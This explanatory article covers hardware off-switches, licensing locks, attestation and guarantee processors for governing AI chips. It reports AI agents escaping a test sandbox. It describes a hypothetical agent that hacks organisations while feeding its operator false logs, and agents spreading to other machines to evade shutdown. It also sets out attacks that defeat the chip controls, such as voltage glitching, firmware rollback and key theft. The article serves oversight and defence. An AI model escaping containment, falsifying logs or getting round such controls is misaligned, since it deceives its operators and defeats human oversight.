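# Hardware off-switches and signed compliance records for AI systems

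## What hardware limits and signed records are

A hardware limit on an AI system is a mechanism in the chip, the power supply or the casing that stops the system or caps what it can compute, and that no change to the system's software will lift. A signed record is a statement about what a machine ran, tested or did, with a digital mark on it that the machine's operator cannot forge. Policy-makers and researchers take an interest in both for related reasons: the limit could enforce a rule about AI, and the record could show an outsider that a company kept the rule. Limits of this sort also go by the name of circuit breakers, after the switches in a fuse box. (A method of training language models has the same name and no connection with them.)

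Both ideas existed before they were applied to AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes malware that prevents a device from rebooting so that security updates can't take effect. The remedy is a timer, inside a protected component that the malware can't reach, that forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving recent signed proof that the device is healthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar mechanisms for AI chips. A chip could shut down or slow down unless it has a licence, a signed permission that expires after a set amount of computing. It could also sign a count of its operations, which a regulator could compare with the threshold above which a developer must report a training run.

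### Why people want them outside the software

Whoever controls software can switch off a control written into it. AI chips already count their memory accesses and arithmetic operations so that programmers can find bugs and slow spots. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters to zero, so a cap on computing that relied on them would bind only users who chose to comply. They use the term "secure meter" for the same kind of counter placed where the user cannot reset it.

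*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), written for NIST, the US standards institute, makes the general case for building security into hardware. Attackers can modify software and firmware (the low-level code built into devices) fairly easily, and both offer many places to attack. Hardware can offer fewer, provided that the code inside it stays small. A "hardware" control that depends on a large body of updatable firmware keeps many of the weaknesses of software.

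The operator of an AI system may want to remove a control because it costs money or slows a project down. The system itself may also get past a control. OpenAI says that in July 2026, agents it was testing left an environment meant to isolate them.

Records have the same weakness as limits. An AI agent's software can log each action, who authorised it and how it turned out, and sign every entry. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, who may be honest and careful. But if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the AI agent's log will still be complete and correctly signed. A flight recorder is more useful to an investigator because parties other than the airline build, seal and open it. Signed hardware records are an attempt to give computer records the same independence.

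### The building blocks

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore hand over the hash of a model today, keep the model secret, and let an inspector confirm years later that a file contains that same model.

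A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which is kept secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the data. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the data are true. Signatures can be trusted only while the private key stays secret, which is why O'Gara and colleagues prefer that a chip generate its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key ever exists outside the chip.

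A signature does not expire by itself, so a cheater could record one good answer and keep replaying it. To prevent this, the checking party picks a new unpredictable number, called a nonce, for each check, and the signer must include it in the signed data. A replayed answer fails because it contains an old nonce.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and from other software. Cloud companies use TEEs to process customers' data without being able to read it. But as O'Gara and colleagues state plainly, the designers of TEEs did not plan for an operator who is under suspicion and has sole access to the machine.

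In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. The word "attestation" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion in policy documents. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) quotes two official American definitions. One is the hardware procedure, and the other is a statement, based on somebody's decision, that a product meets certain requirements. A supplier could issue that kind of statement without any special chip.

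A receipt is a signed record that a particular action, test or computation took place. In the same 2026 architecture, the word has a narrower meaning. A company submits a signed statement to a log that accepts new entries and never deletes old ones, and the log's keeper returns a receipt proving that the statement was added. The receipt is not evidence that the statement is true, but it makes it hard for the company to hide or rewrite the statement later. Receipts are meant to let others hold dishonest companies to account, not to stop those companies from issuing statements.

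### One attestation, step by step

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, which also describes the hostage timer. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, and it defines roles and terms but does not prescribe a message format. The Attester is the device that provides evidence about itself, the Verifier checks that evidence, and the Relying Party acts on the result. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device.

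A hospital might send patient records to a rented server only if the server is running one approved version of an AI program.

1. In advance, the chip's manufacturer certifies the chip's public key. The supplier of the approved program provides the hashes that a correct installation should produce, which RFC 9334 calls Reference Values.
2. The Verifier sends the server a fresh nonce.
3. The chip collects measurements, that is, hashes of the code on the server. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that starts the machine before letting it run. The start-up program hashes the core of the operating system, and the operating system can hash the AI program in turn.
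4. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce and sends them off. This package is the Evidence.
5. The Verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the Reference Values. It then signs a verdict, the Attestation Result.
6. The hospital, as Relying Party, reads the verdict, applies its own policy and sends the records or keeps them.

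The order of measuring in the third step is what makes the method work. Each layer measures the next one before the next one starts, so a doctored operating system comes too late to hide its own hash. One common way to store the results is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component whose registers software can add to but cannot overwrite at will. When a component loads, the new register value is the hash of the old value joined to the component's hash:

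R(new) = H( R(old) ‖ H(component) )

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. The Verifier can require an answer within, say, ten seconds of sending the nonce, but the chip may be signing measurements it took when the server started up weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because a Verifier that needs to know the age of the measurements has to trust the device to report it correctly. If someone alters the program in memory after start-up and nothing measures it again, the evidence will still match.

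Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange. A software imitation of a TPM held a stand-in hash for an AI model in one of its registers, and the signed data also covered the hash of an action's recorded outcome. With the right model hash and a new nonce, the check passed. When Sokolov put in a different hash, as if someone had swapped the model, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected value. The check also failed when Sokolov replayed the earlier answer under a new nonce, and when he paired the genuine answer with a forged outcome. These four cases show that the logic is consistent. The experiment used no real chip or model file, so it didn't test whether a real chip would keep its key from a determined attacker.

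### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People tend to credit a valid attestation with more than it establishes, so it helps to distinguish four claims: that the chip is genuine, that it loaded specific code, that a specific computation or action took place, and that the system behaves safely.

Proof that a chip is genuine depends on the manufacturer's certificate and on the chip's private key staying secret. If the owner can extract the key and copy it to another device, that device can impersonate the chip from anywhere. Someone who steals keys from the factory can also forge evidence for chips that no one has tampered with.

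The Verifier can tell which code the chip loaded only if the measurement covers that code. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually stored in a separate file, so an attestation that stops at the operating system doesn't show which model is running. Sokolov notes that not all deployments today also measure the model. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and a match shows the hospital only that the code is the expected code. If the approved version has a flaw, every server running it will still pass.

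Evidence that a computation or action took place requires more again. The hardware has to bind the result to the attested state, for instance by including the result's hash in what it signs. Even then there are gaps:

- Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an outsider who reruns the model on the same input will often get a different output. The binding shows that the operator tied this outcome to this machine state at about this time. It doesn't show that the model would produce the outcome again.
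- A security chip signs what it receives. If the input was false, the signature is a perfectly good signature on something false.
- A record of one computation gives no information about computations that nobody recorded. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to split work among several data centres or to report only some of it.

The last gap matters most for regulation, where an inspector usually needs to find out whether a company did something it had promised not to do. The inspector cannot tell from genuine signed records without also knowing that every relevant chip was producing them.

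Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour by hiding instructions in the material it reads, which leaves the model and its hash unchanged. Signed records can still show that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test, without the model's owner having to reveal the weights to the tester. Whether a good score means the model will behave safely in use depends on the test, and cryptography cannot settle that question.

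### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users and their secrets from intruders. Hardware limits and signed records may instead have to withstand tampering by the user, who owns the building, employs the engineers and has plenty of time to take the machine apart. Their security therefore depends a good deal on the physical protection around the chip and its keys.

Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it, but does not prevent the interference. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference hard, or destroys what the attacker was after. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if defeating it is too expensive for some attackers but not for all. They use a separate term, tamper-respondent, for devices that react to an intrusion, for example by erasing their keys when someone opens the casing.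 They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to break. How close existing products come to meeting any of these definitions for large, hot AI chips is still an open research question.

A tamper-evident seal works only if someone inspects it, and it suits records better than limits. If an inspector finds the seal on a recording device broken, she can reject the records and ask why. If the device was meant to enforce a limit, the forbidden training run may be over by the time she arrives.

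### What to ask of any such mechanism

These mechanisms differ in what they stop or prove. A power switch can stop all computing on a machine, but it may not provide any proof of what ran before. A signed count of operations can prove how much a chip computed without preventing the operator from computing more.

O'Gara and colleagues classify attackers using a scale of three settings from Aarne and colleagues. In the mildest setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught. In the middle setting, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In the most severe, they spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Tamper evidence may deter attackers in the first two settings, but it does little to deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly.

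Finally, attestation still requires trust, but in the chip's manufacturer and the Verifier rather than the operator, as Sokolov concedes. In a licensing scheme, the keys belong to an authoriser, the party or group that issues the licences, which can shut down other people's chips by ceasing to issue them. A similar dispute arose in the United States in the 1990s, when the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telecommunications equipment. The chip had a built-in way for government agencies to access the voice messages passing through it, and worries about privacy and leaks kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any change to their rules unless several international parties had approved it, so that no single government could use the mechanism for its own ends.

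## Off-switches in the power supply and in the chip

The simplest circuit breaker for an AI system is a switch in its electricity supply, which needs no new technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system is technically fairly simple if it runs only in data centres.

Legal authority to order a shutdown is a separate question. The British MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that there is "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His proposed amendment to a cyber security bill would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of whole data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues,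 2026) finds that federal and state officials in the United States also could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. It adds that if the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

### Checking that the power is off

A complete shutdown of a large site is hard to hide because the electricity company would see the load disappear. In Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Shannon Miller, whose company works on local power systems, says that a one-gigawatt data centre is equivalent to a city the size of Boston.

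But the meter at the grid connection measures only power drawn from the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they had lost grid power. Anyone relying on the electricity company's figures would have concluded that those sites had shut down.

So someone has to look at the site itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using infrared satellite images to find hidden data centres, and these images should also reveal a site that still gives off heat after its official closure. Inspectors on the ground can check the generators and count the chips. They need to count the chips because a chip without power still works, and its owner can move it and plug it in elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors also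 install security cameras, mainly to check that the declared chips stay in place. These cameras could be tamper-evident, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites a precedent from nuclear arms control, where inspectors count the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles. The START I treaty also provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

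An order to switch off only some racks is harder to check, because power readings are most useful when they should be zero. The site still draws power, and the outsider has to work out what the remaining machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that identifying a chip's workload from its power consumption will be difficult when a well-resourced government is trying to mislead the inspectors.

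### What else goes dark

Cutting the power to a building stops everything in it, including work for customers unconnected to the emergency. To make a narrower cut, the operator must know which machines serve which users. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic did this in software, but an operator told to cut power to "the racks running this model" could face the same difficulty.

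A shutdown may cut off users who run essential services. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure. A shutdown meant to protect a power company or a hospital could take away a system that it needs to operate.

Abruptly cutting power to data centres can also destabilise the grid. IBTimes UK's *'Over-Revving the Engine'* describes an incident in Northern Virginia in which dozens of data centres dropped off the grid together, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators scrambled to stabilise the system. An emergency order covering several large sites could cause a similar shock unless the authorities staged the cuts, which would take time.

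### Chips in unknown places

To cut the power to an AI system, the authorities need to know where it is running. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. Capable systems also run across many computers at once, so, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says, there is no single plug to pull.

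Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an AI agent can set itself up on other machines faster than anyone can detect it and order one. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers. They list approaches for further research, including turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

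Authorities cannot reach smuggled and stolen chips because they do not know who has them, but a lock inside a chip would stay with it wherever it went.

### Offline licensing

A deadman's switch turns a system off unless permission to run keeps being renewed. Offline licensing, which Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues proposed before 2025, puts such a switch in an AI chip. The chip needs no internet connection because its owner can get the licence another way, such as by email on a separate computer.

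Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a stored licence and makes four checks:

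- The identity number matches the chip.
- The serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a sensible number, for instance not negative.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the firmware records the licence's serial number so the owner can't reuse it, and the chip runs until the allowance reaches zero. Without a valid licence, the chip does no computing. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last nearly six days at an assumed two billion cycles a second.

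Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every AI chip can count them, and they are enough for this design, which only needs to turn chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, such as energy use and data transfers, and note that using several would make tampering harder. As a commercial precedent, they cite Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells licences that unlock features of its server processors.

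The firmware version is attractive because it could be ready quickly. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support it within a year, and public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the security features it needs. Relying on those features creates weaknesses. An owner could reinstall older firmware that has no lock, unless the chip blocks rollbacks. An owner could also save up licences while the regulator still issues them, so Petrie suggests that before granting new licences, regulators demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

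Memory is a less obvious problem. The safest place to record used licences is in tiny fuses that the chip can burn once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each, so withholding the next licence could take as long as 18 days to shut the chip down.

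The firmware design's main weakness is that it has single points of failure. Petrie accepts that physical attacks can defeat it, but relies on them being expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the one lock with thousands. The manufacturer would scatter small circuits called security blocks through the chip, in among the logic that does the ordinary work. Each block is a separate deadman's switch with its own allowance. It gets permission in four steps:

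1. The block generates a nonce, and the chip sends it out to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a specified amount to its usage allowance.

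The allowance starts at 0 whenever the chip powers on. It rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block authorises. While the allowance is 0, the block halts the logic it controls.

Petrie chose a deadman's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Resetting the allowance to 0 also helps with chips in known places. After the switch in the power supply cuts the electricity, restoring power is not enough to restart the chips, because the lock in each chip requires a new licence for every block.

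The security of the blocks depends on very little around them. An attacker who reads the public key out of the circuit gains nothing. The parts of the chip that carry nonces and licences need less protection than the blocks, because altering a licence in transit only makes the signature check fail.

### Why an attacker must beat most of the blocks

Each block does a small job that the chip needs. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block's allowance runs out, the routing stops. A fault in any one part spoils the whole computation, so unlocking a single block achieves almost nothing. The attacker has to get the halted blocks working again without damaging their logic.

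Petrie says in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that getting past a majority would be enough. The number would depend on how many blocks are in the path of the attacker's program, so Petrie wants auditors to check the layout for paths that no block controls.

If an attacker could defeat any one block with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of defeating all 10,000 on a chip would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44. Real attacks on a single circuit are often less reliable. An attacker can disturb the voltage or fire a laser at the instant a circuit makes its check. Petrie proposes that blocks make their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't disrupt them all, and that detectors reset the allowance when they sense an attack. An attacker could also try to rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam, but the most common of these tools are too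 coarse for the features of the newest AI chips, and every chip would need thousands of precise edits.

The calculation above assumes that the blocks fail independently, which would not hold if their shared design had a flaw. If 10,000 identical blocks contain the same logical error, the same attack unlocks all of them. A stolen signing key also unlocks every block, without anyone tampering with the chip. Having many blocks protects against attacks that must defeat each block separately.

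Petrie bases the case for the design on published circuit sizes and the known limits of attackers' tools, not on a test chip. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie's "ambitious" case is an openly hostile state that may have helped design or make the chips.

### Working through the numbers

A compact published circuit for checking this type of signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

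40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This figure is a share of the transistors, which Petrie uses to approximate the share of chip area. The design work is likely to be a greater drawback than the added area, because thousands of extra blocks complicate the layout and a faulty block could halt a chip that its owner has permission to run.

If a nonce ever repeated, an attacker could reuse the old licence that went with it. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A footnote estimates how many licences an attacker might have collected from a million chips over five years, at two licences per block per day. It prints 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total of 36 trillion licences needs 10,000:

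10,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 3.65 × 10^13

Dividing by 2^128 gives a chance of about 10^-25 that a new nonce matches an old one. With 1,000 blocks the chance would be ten times smaller, so the slip makes no practical difference. The result depends on the random numbers being properly random, and Petrie would combine several sources to make them harder to bias.

Petrie also says that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which fits the smaller number of blocks. At 16 bytes each, 1,000 nonces come to 16 kilobytes and 10,000 come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but the operator of an isolated data centre may object to letting out any data that look random, since stolen information could be hidden in them.

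### Blocks without random numbers, public keys or cryptography

Petrie would mix several kinds of block in the same chip to guard against a flaw shared by all the blocks. Each kind leaves out something that an attacker might have learned to break.

Random number generators are difficult to verify, so one variant of the block doesn't use one. It makes its nonce by joining its identity number to a count of the licences it has used. It records each licence by programming one bit of an antifuse memory, in which each bit can be changed only once. Daily licences for five years need about 1,825 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000. Writing to an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to disable that supply.

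A second variant avoids public keys because a future quantum computer might break the common public-key methods. Instead, the block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key and use it with AES-256, a standard encryption method, to authenticate the licence. The chip now holds a secret worth extracting, so Petrie proposes giving blocks different keys to prevent one extracted key from unlocking many blocks.

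The last variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer programs 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. A random nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits in those positions. Each licence reveals some of the secret bits, so these blocks would use monthly licences, and Petrie allows for about 100 of them over five years. By then an eavesdropper could know as many as 5,000 of the bits. On average, the eavesdropper would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence, which takes roughly 2^25, or 34 million, attempts. If the block imposes a one-second delay on each attempt, this would take about a year.

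The margin here is thin, because some nonces will happen to select mostly bits the attacker already knows. If every failed guess brings a new nonce, the expected number of attempts falls to (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million, which would take weeks. But each success would gain only a month's allowance on one block. This variant makes sense as an addition to the others, which is how Petrie presents it.

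### The delay between refusal and shutdown

Refusing a licence does nothing to a chip that still has some allowance left. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second on each chip, and the authoriser decides to stop it just after issuing a day's allowance. Before the chips halt, they can still perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 operations

Regulatory proposals often mention 10^25 operations as an initial ceiling for a training run. A former US executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10^26. The same cluster would get through the following amounts on longer or shorter licences:

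| Allowance, in full-speed running time | Operations before the cluster halts |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 |

A day's allowance is therefore almost enough for a training run at the lower figure, and a month's allowance is more than enough for one at the higher figure. Running the chips slowly doesn't reduce the total, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. An owner could leave a chip switched on but idle and use the allowance later.

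If a chip mixes daily and monthly blocks, the parts that the daily blocks control stop working when those blocks run out, so the mix does not extend the delay to a month.

A day's delay is tolerable for a training run that will last months, but it could be far too long when an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers. OpenAI's revised emergency procedure, as Axios describes it, requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A lock with daily licences could back up such a procedure but couldn't replace it.

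### A global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would use offline licensing internationally to stop AI training runs above an agreed amount of computing. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and, in normal times, could approve renewals automatically. It would refuse renewal if, for example, someone had moved the chips to a prohibited country. To pause AI development more generally, it would stop renewing licences for the relevant chips.

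The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines hardware controls with systems for tracking chips and laws on their production and export. They compare the three to the legs of a tripod. Tracking is necessary because a lock can only stop a chip that contains one. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed a similar licence in 2024, wants countries to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip has the mechanism.

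That would take a long time with new hardware, because, as Petrie notes, chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the ones already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the security blocks as on-chip metering, which it calls the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. A firmware update could cover some existing chips sooner. In an earlier paper, Petrie suggests that governments compel the update where they can, and elsewhere make it a condition of favourable treatment under export rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. They say they do not assume that the political will exists.

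A fixed limit on computing also goes out of date, because developers need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Even with an up-to-date limit, a chip's licence restricts only that chip, so checking the total for a training run requires counting operations across many chips.

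Chip makers and some policy analysts oppose the whole approach. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) points out that an authoriser able to stop a company's chips could also demand things in return for leaving them on. Under the think tank's proposal, for example, operators who refused to report how they were using their chips could be cut off.

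### Who holds the keys

Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open who should authorise chips, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. Whoever authorises them must protect the signing keys from theft and loss, and must be able to deliver licences when the network is down.

A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences for every block that accepts it. Nobody could then replace the matching public key, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips, and would store the keys in hardware security modules, which can use a key without revealing it. The main protection is a quorum, which requires several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence.

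The 2024 paper gives a quorum of two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example. If there were nine regulators, a licence would need six signatures, and a thief would have to obtain six keys. But any four regulators could stop every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. If all nine had to sign, theft would be even harder, but a single regulator could shut everything down. Under a deadman's switch, failure to agree turns the chips off instead of leaving things as they are, as an ordinary veto would. The quorum therefore determines who can cause a shutdown as well as who can prevent one.

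If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would be permanently useless. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several parts of the world. Each backup gives thieves another target, but requiring a quorum of keys reduces that risk because a single stolen key would not be enough.

For network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences give engineers time to restore the connection, but they also let chips run for longer after a refusal. Longer licences do not help after a power failure, which wipes the allowances. A region recovering from a blackout would need new licences for all its chips at about the same time, possibly while its communications were still damaged.

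No licence length solves all of these problems. Short licences suit an authoriser who fears a sudden emergency and trusts the network, while hospitals and utilities that depend on the chips would want long ones.

### A licence does not judge what runs on the chip

A security block checks a nonce and a signature but has no information about the program it allows to run. The same licence permits a weather forecast, a medical study or the training of a prohibited model, and withholding the licence stops all of them.

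The decision to grant or refuse therefore depends on information from elsewhere. Petrie's earlier paper suggests that the application could ask for the owner's identity, location and purpose, but nothing in the chip ties the licence to the stated purpose. Colgan and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which an AI agent breaks into several hundred organisations while feeding false logs to the firm that operates it. The firm is a paying customer in good standing and sees nothing wrong. Under a licensing scheme, the firm would probably have kept receiving renewals, especially if the authoriser approved them automatically.

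The authoriser also cannot tell from the off-switch whether it has worked. It knows that it has stopped sending licences, but the blocks do not confirm that the chip has halted, and it would receive no signal if an owner had found a way round the locks. Inspectors and power readings could show whether chips in known places had halted. For missing chips, outsiders would have to rely on the design being sound and on the manufacturer having built it into every chip. Petrie would check the� second of these by taking apart a sample.

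Petrie suggests two extensions for future work. Licences could permit only specific model weights or approved workloads, and the security blocks could sign a log of the computations they allowed. Both would require the chip to identify what it was running, but the blocks in the current design only count operations.

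## A guarantee processor sealed in with the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a more ambitious design than Petrie's off-switches, because they would examine a chip's work as well as count its operations. Each AI chip would share a sealed casing with a small second computer, the guarantee processor, which would monitor what goes into and out of the chip. The processor could block work that breaks an agreed rule and sign statements about the chip's work for outsiders to check.

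The idea came from David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA. Two documents set it out in August 2024: a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, and an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned a fuller study, published in three parts in April 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and the other two parts cover the engineering and the international politics.

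### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor has to check the AI chip's work without being as complicated as that chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making the processor powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It could then recalculate a random sample of the chip's results and check whether they match. The processor would also need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and hardware for checking signatures.

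The guarantee processor could check the contents of the AI chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power consumption. An owner who wanted to deceive the processor would have to falsify all of these consistently.

A small processor is also easier for outsiders to audit. The designers could publish its plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets, and auditors could compare the plans with scans of randomly chosen devices. Petrie and Aarne also consider fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, so that two could outvote a third that had a backdoor. They add that more processors may make it easier for a compromised one to sabotage the chip.

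### The enclosure and its tamper response

The secure enclosure is meant to prevent an owner from opening the casing and feeding the guarantee processor false readings or cutting it out of the circuit. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a device that only signs records of past work, but if the device enforces a rule, the enclosure has to react before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor.

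One way to detect a break-in is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors could watch for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes, and a battery would keep them all running if someone unplugged the machine. Alternatively, the device could derive its secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds.

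When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs its statements. The attacker can then no longer forge records in the device's name. But the AI chip might still be usable for prohibited work, so the response can also include destroying it. Petrie and Aarne list three methods:

- Capacitors store charge during normal use and release it into critical circuits. This suits existing chips because the AI chip itself needs no changes.
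- Antifuses permanently change the chip's wiring in thousands or millions of places. The manufacturer has to design them into the chip.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, melts parts of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

In the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, tampering always disabled the chip. The 2025 version makes this optional.

The tamper response is a self-contained system that the guarantee processor does not control. The guarantee processor accepts updates and messages from outside, so a hacker or a hostile government could try to take it over. If the processor could set off the tamper response, one malicious update might destroy every AI chip in a country. Petrie and colleagues keep the two apart so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. The guarantee processor can still stop the AI chip from working, for instance when a licence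 runs out, but a new licence would start it again.

Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security devices that already have such enclosures. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam and using radio signals to check that nobody has altered the foam's shape.

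Maintenance is another difficulty, because ideally nobody would ever reopen the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would be more likely to contain a part that needs repair, and one successful break-in would expose every chip inside.

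### Three ways to build it

The guarantee processor could be an existing component with new firmware, an addition to existing machines, or part of a new AI chip.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on an existing component | Needs no new hardware and may have direct access to the chip's state | Outsiders cannot easily audit a closed design |
| Retrofitted hardware | Other companies can build it for chips already in use | Easier to disconnect or to feed false data |
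| Integrated into the AI chip or its circuit board | Sees the most and is hardest to remove | Needs the chip designer's help and cannot cover chips already sold |

Nvidia's chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that could serve the firmware route. One of them can access everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. The chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but a well-timed voltage disturbance may defeat that check.

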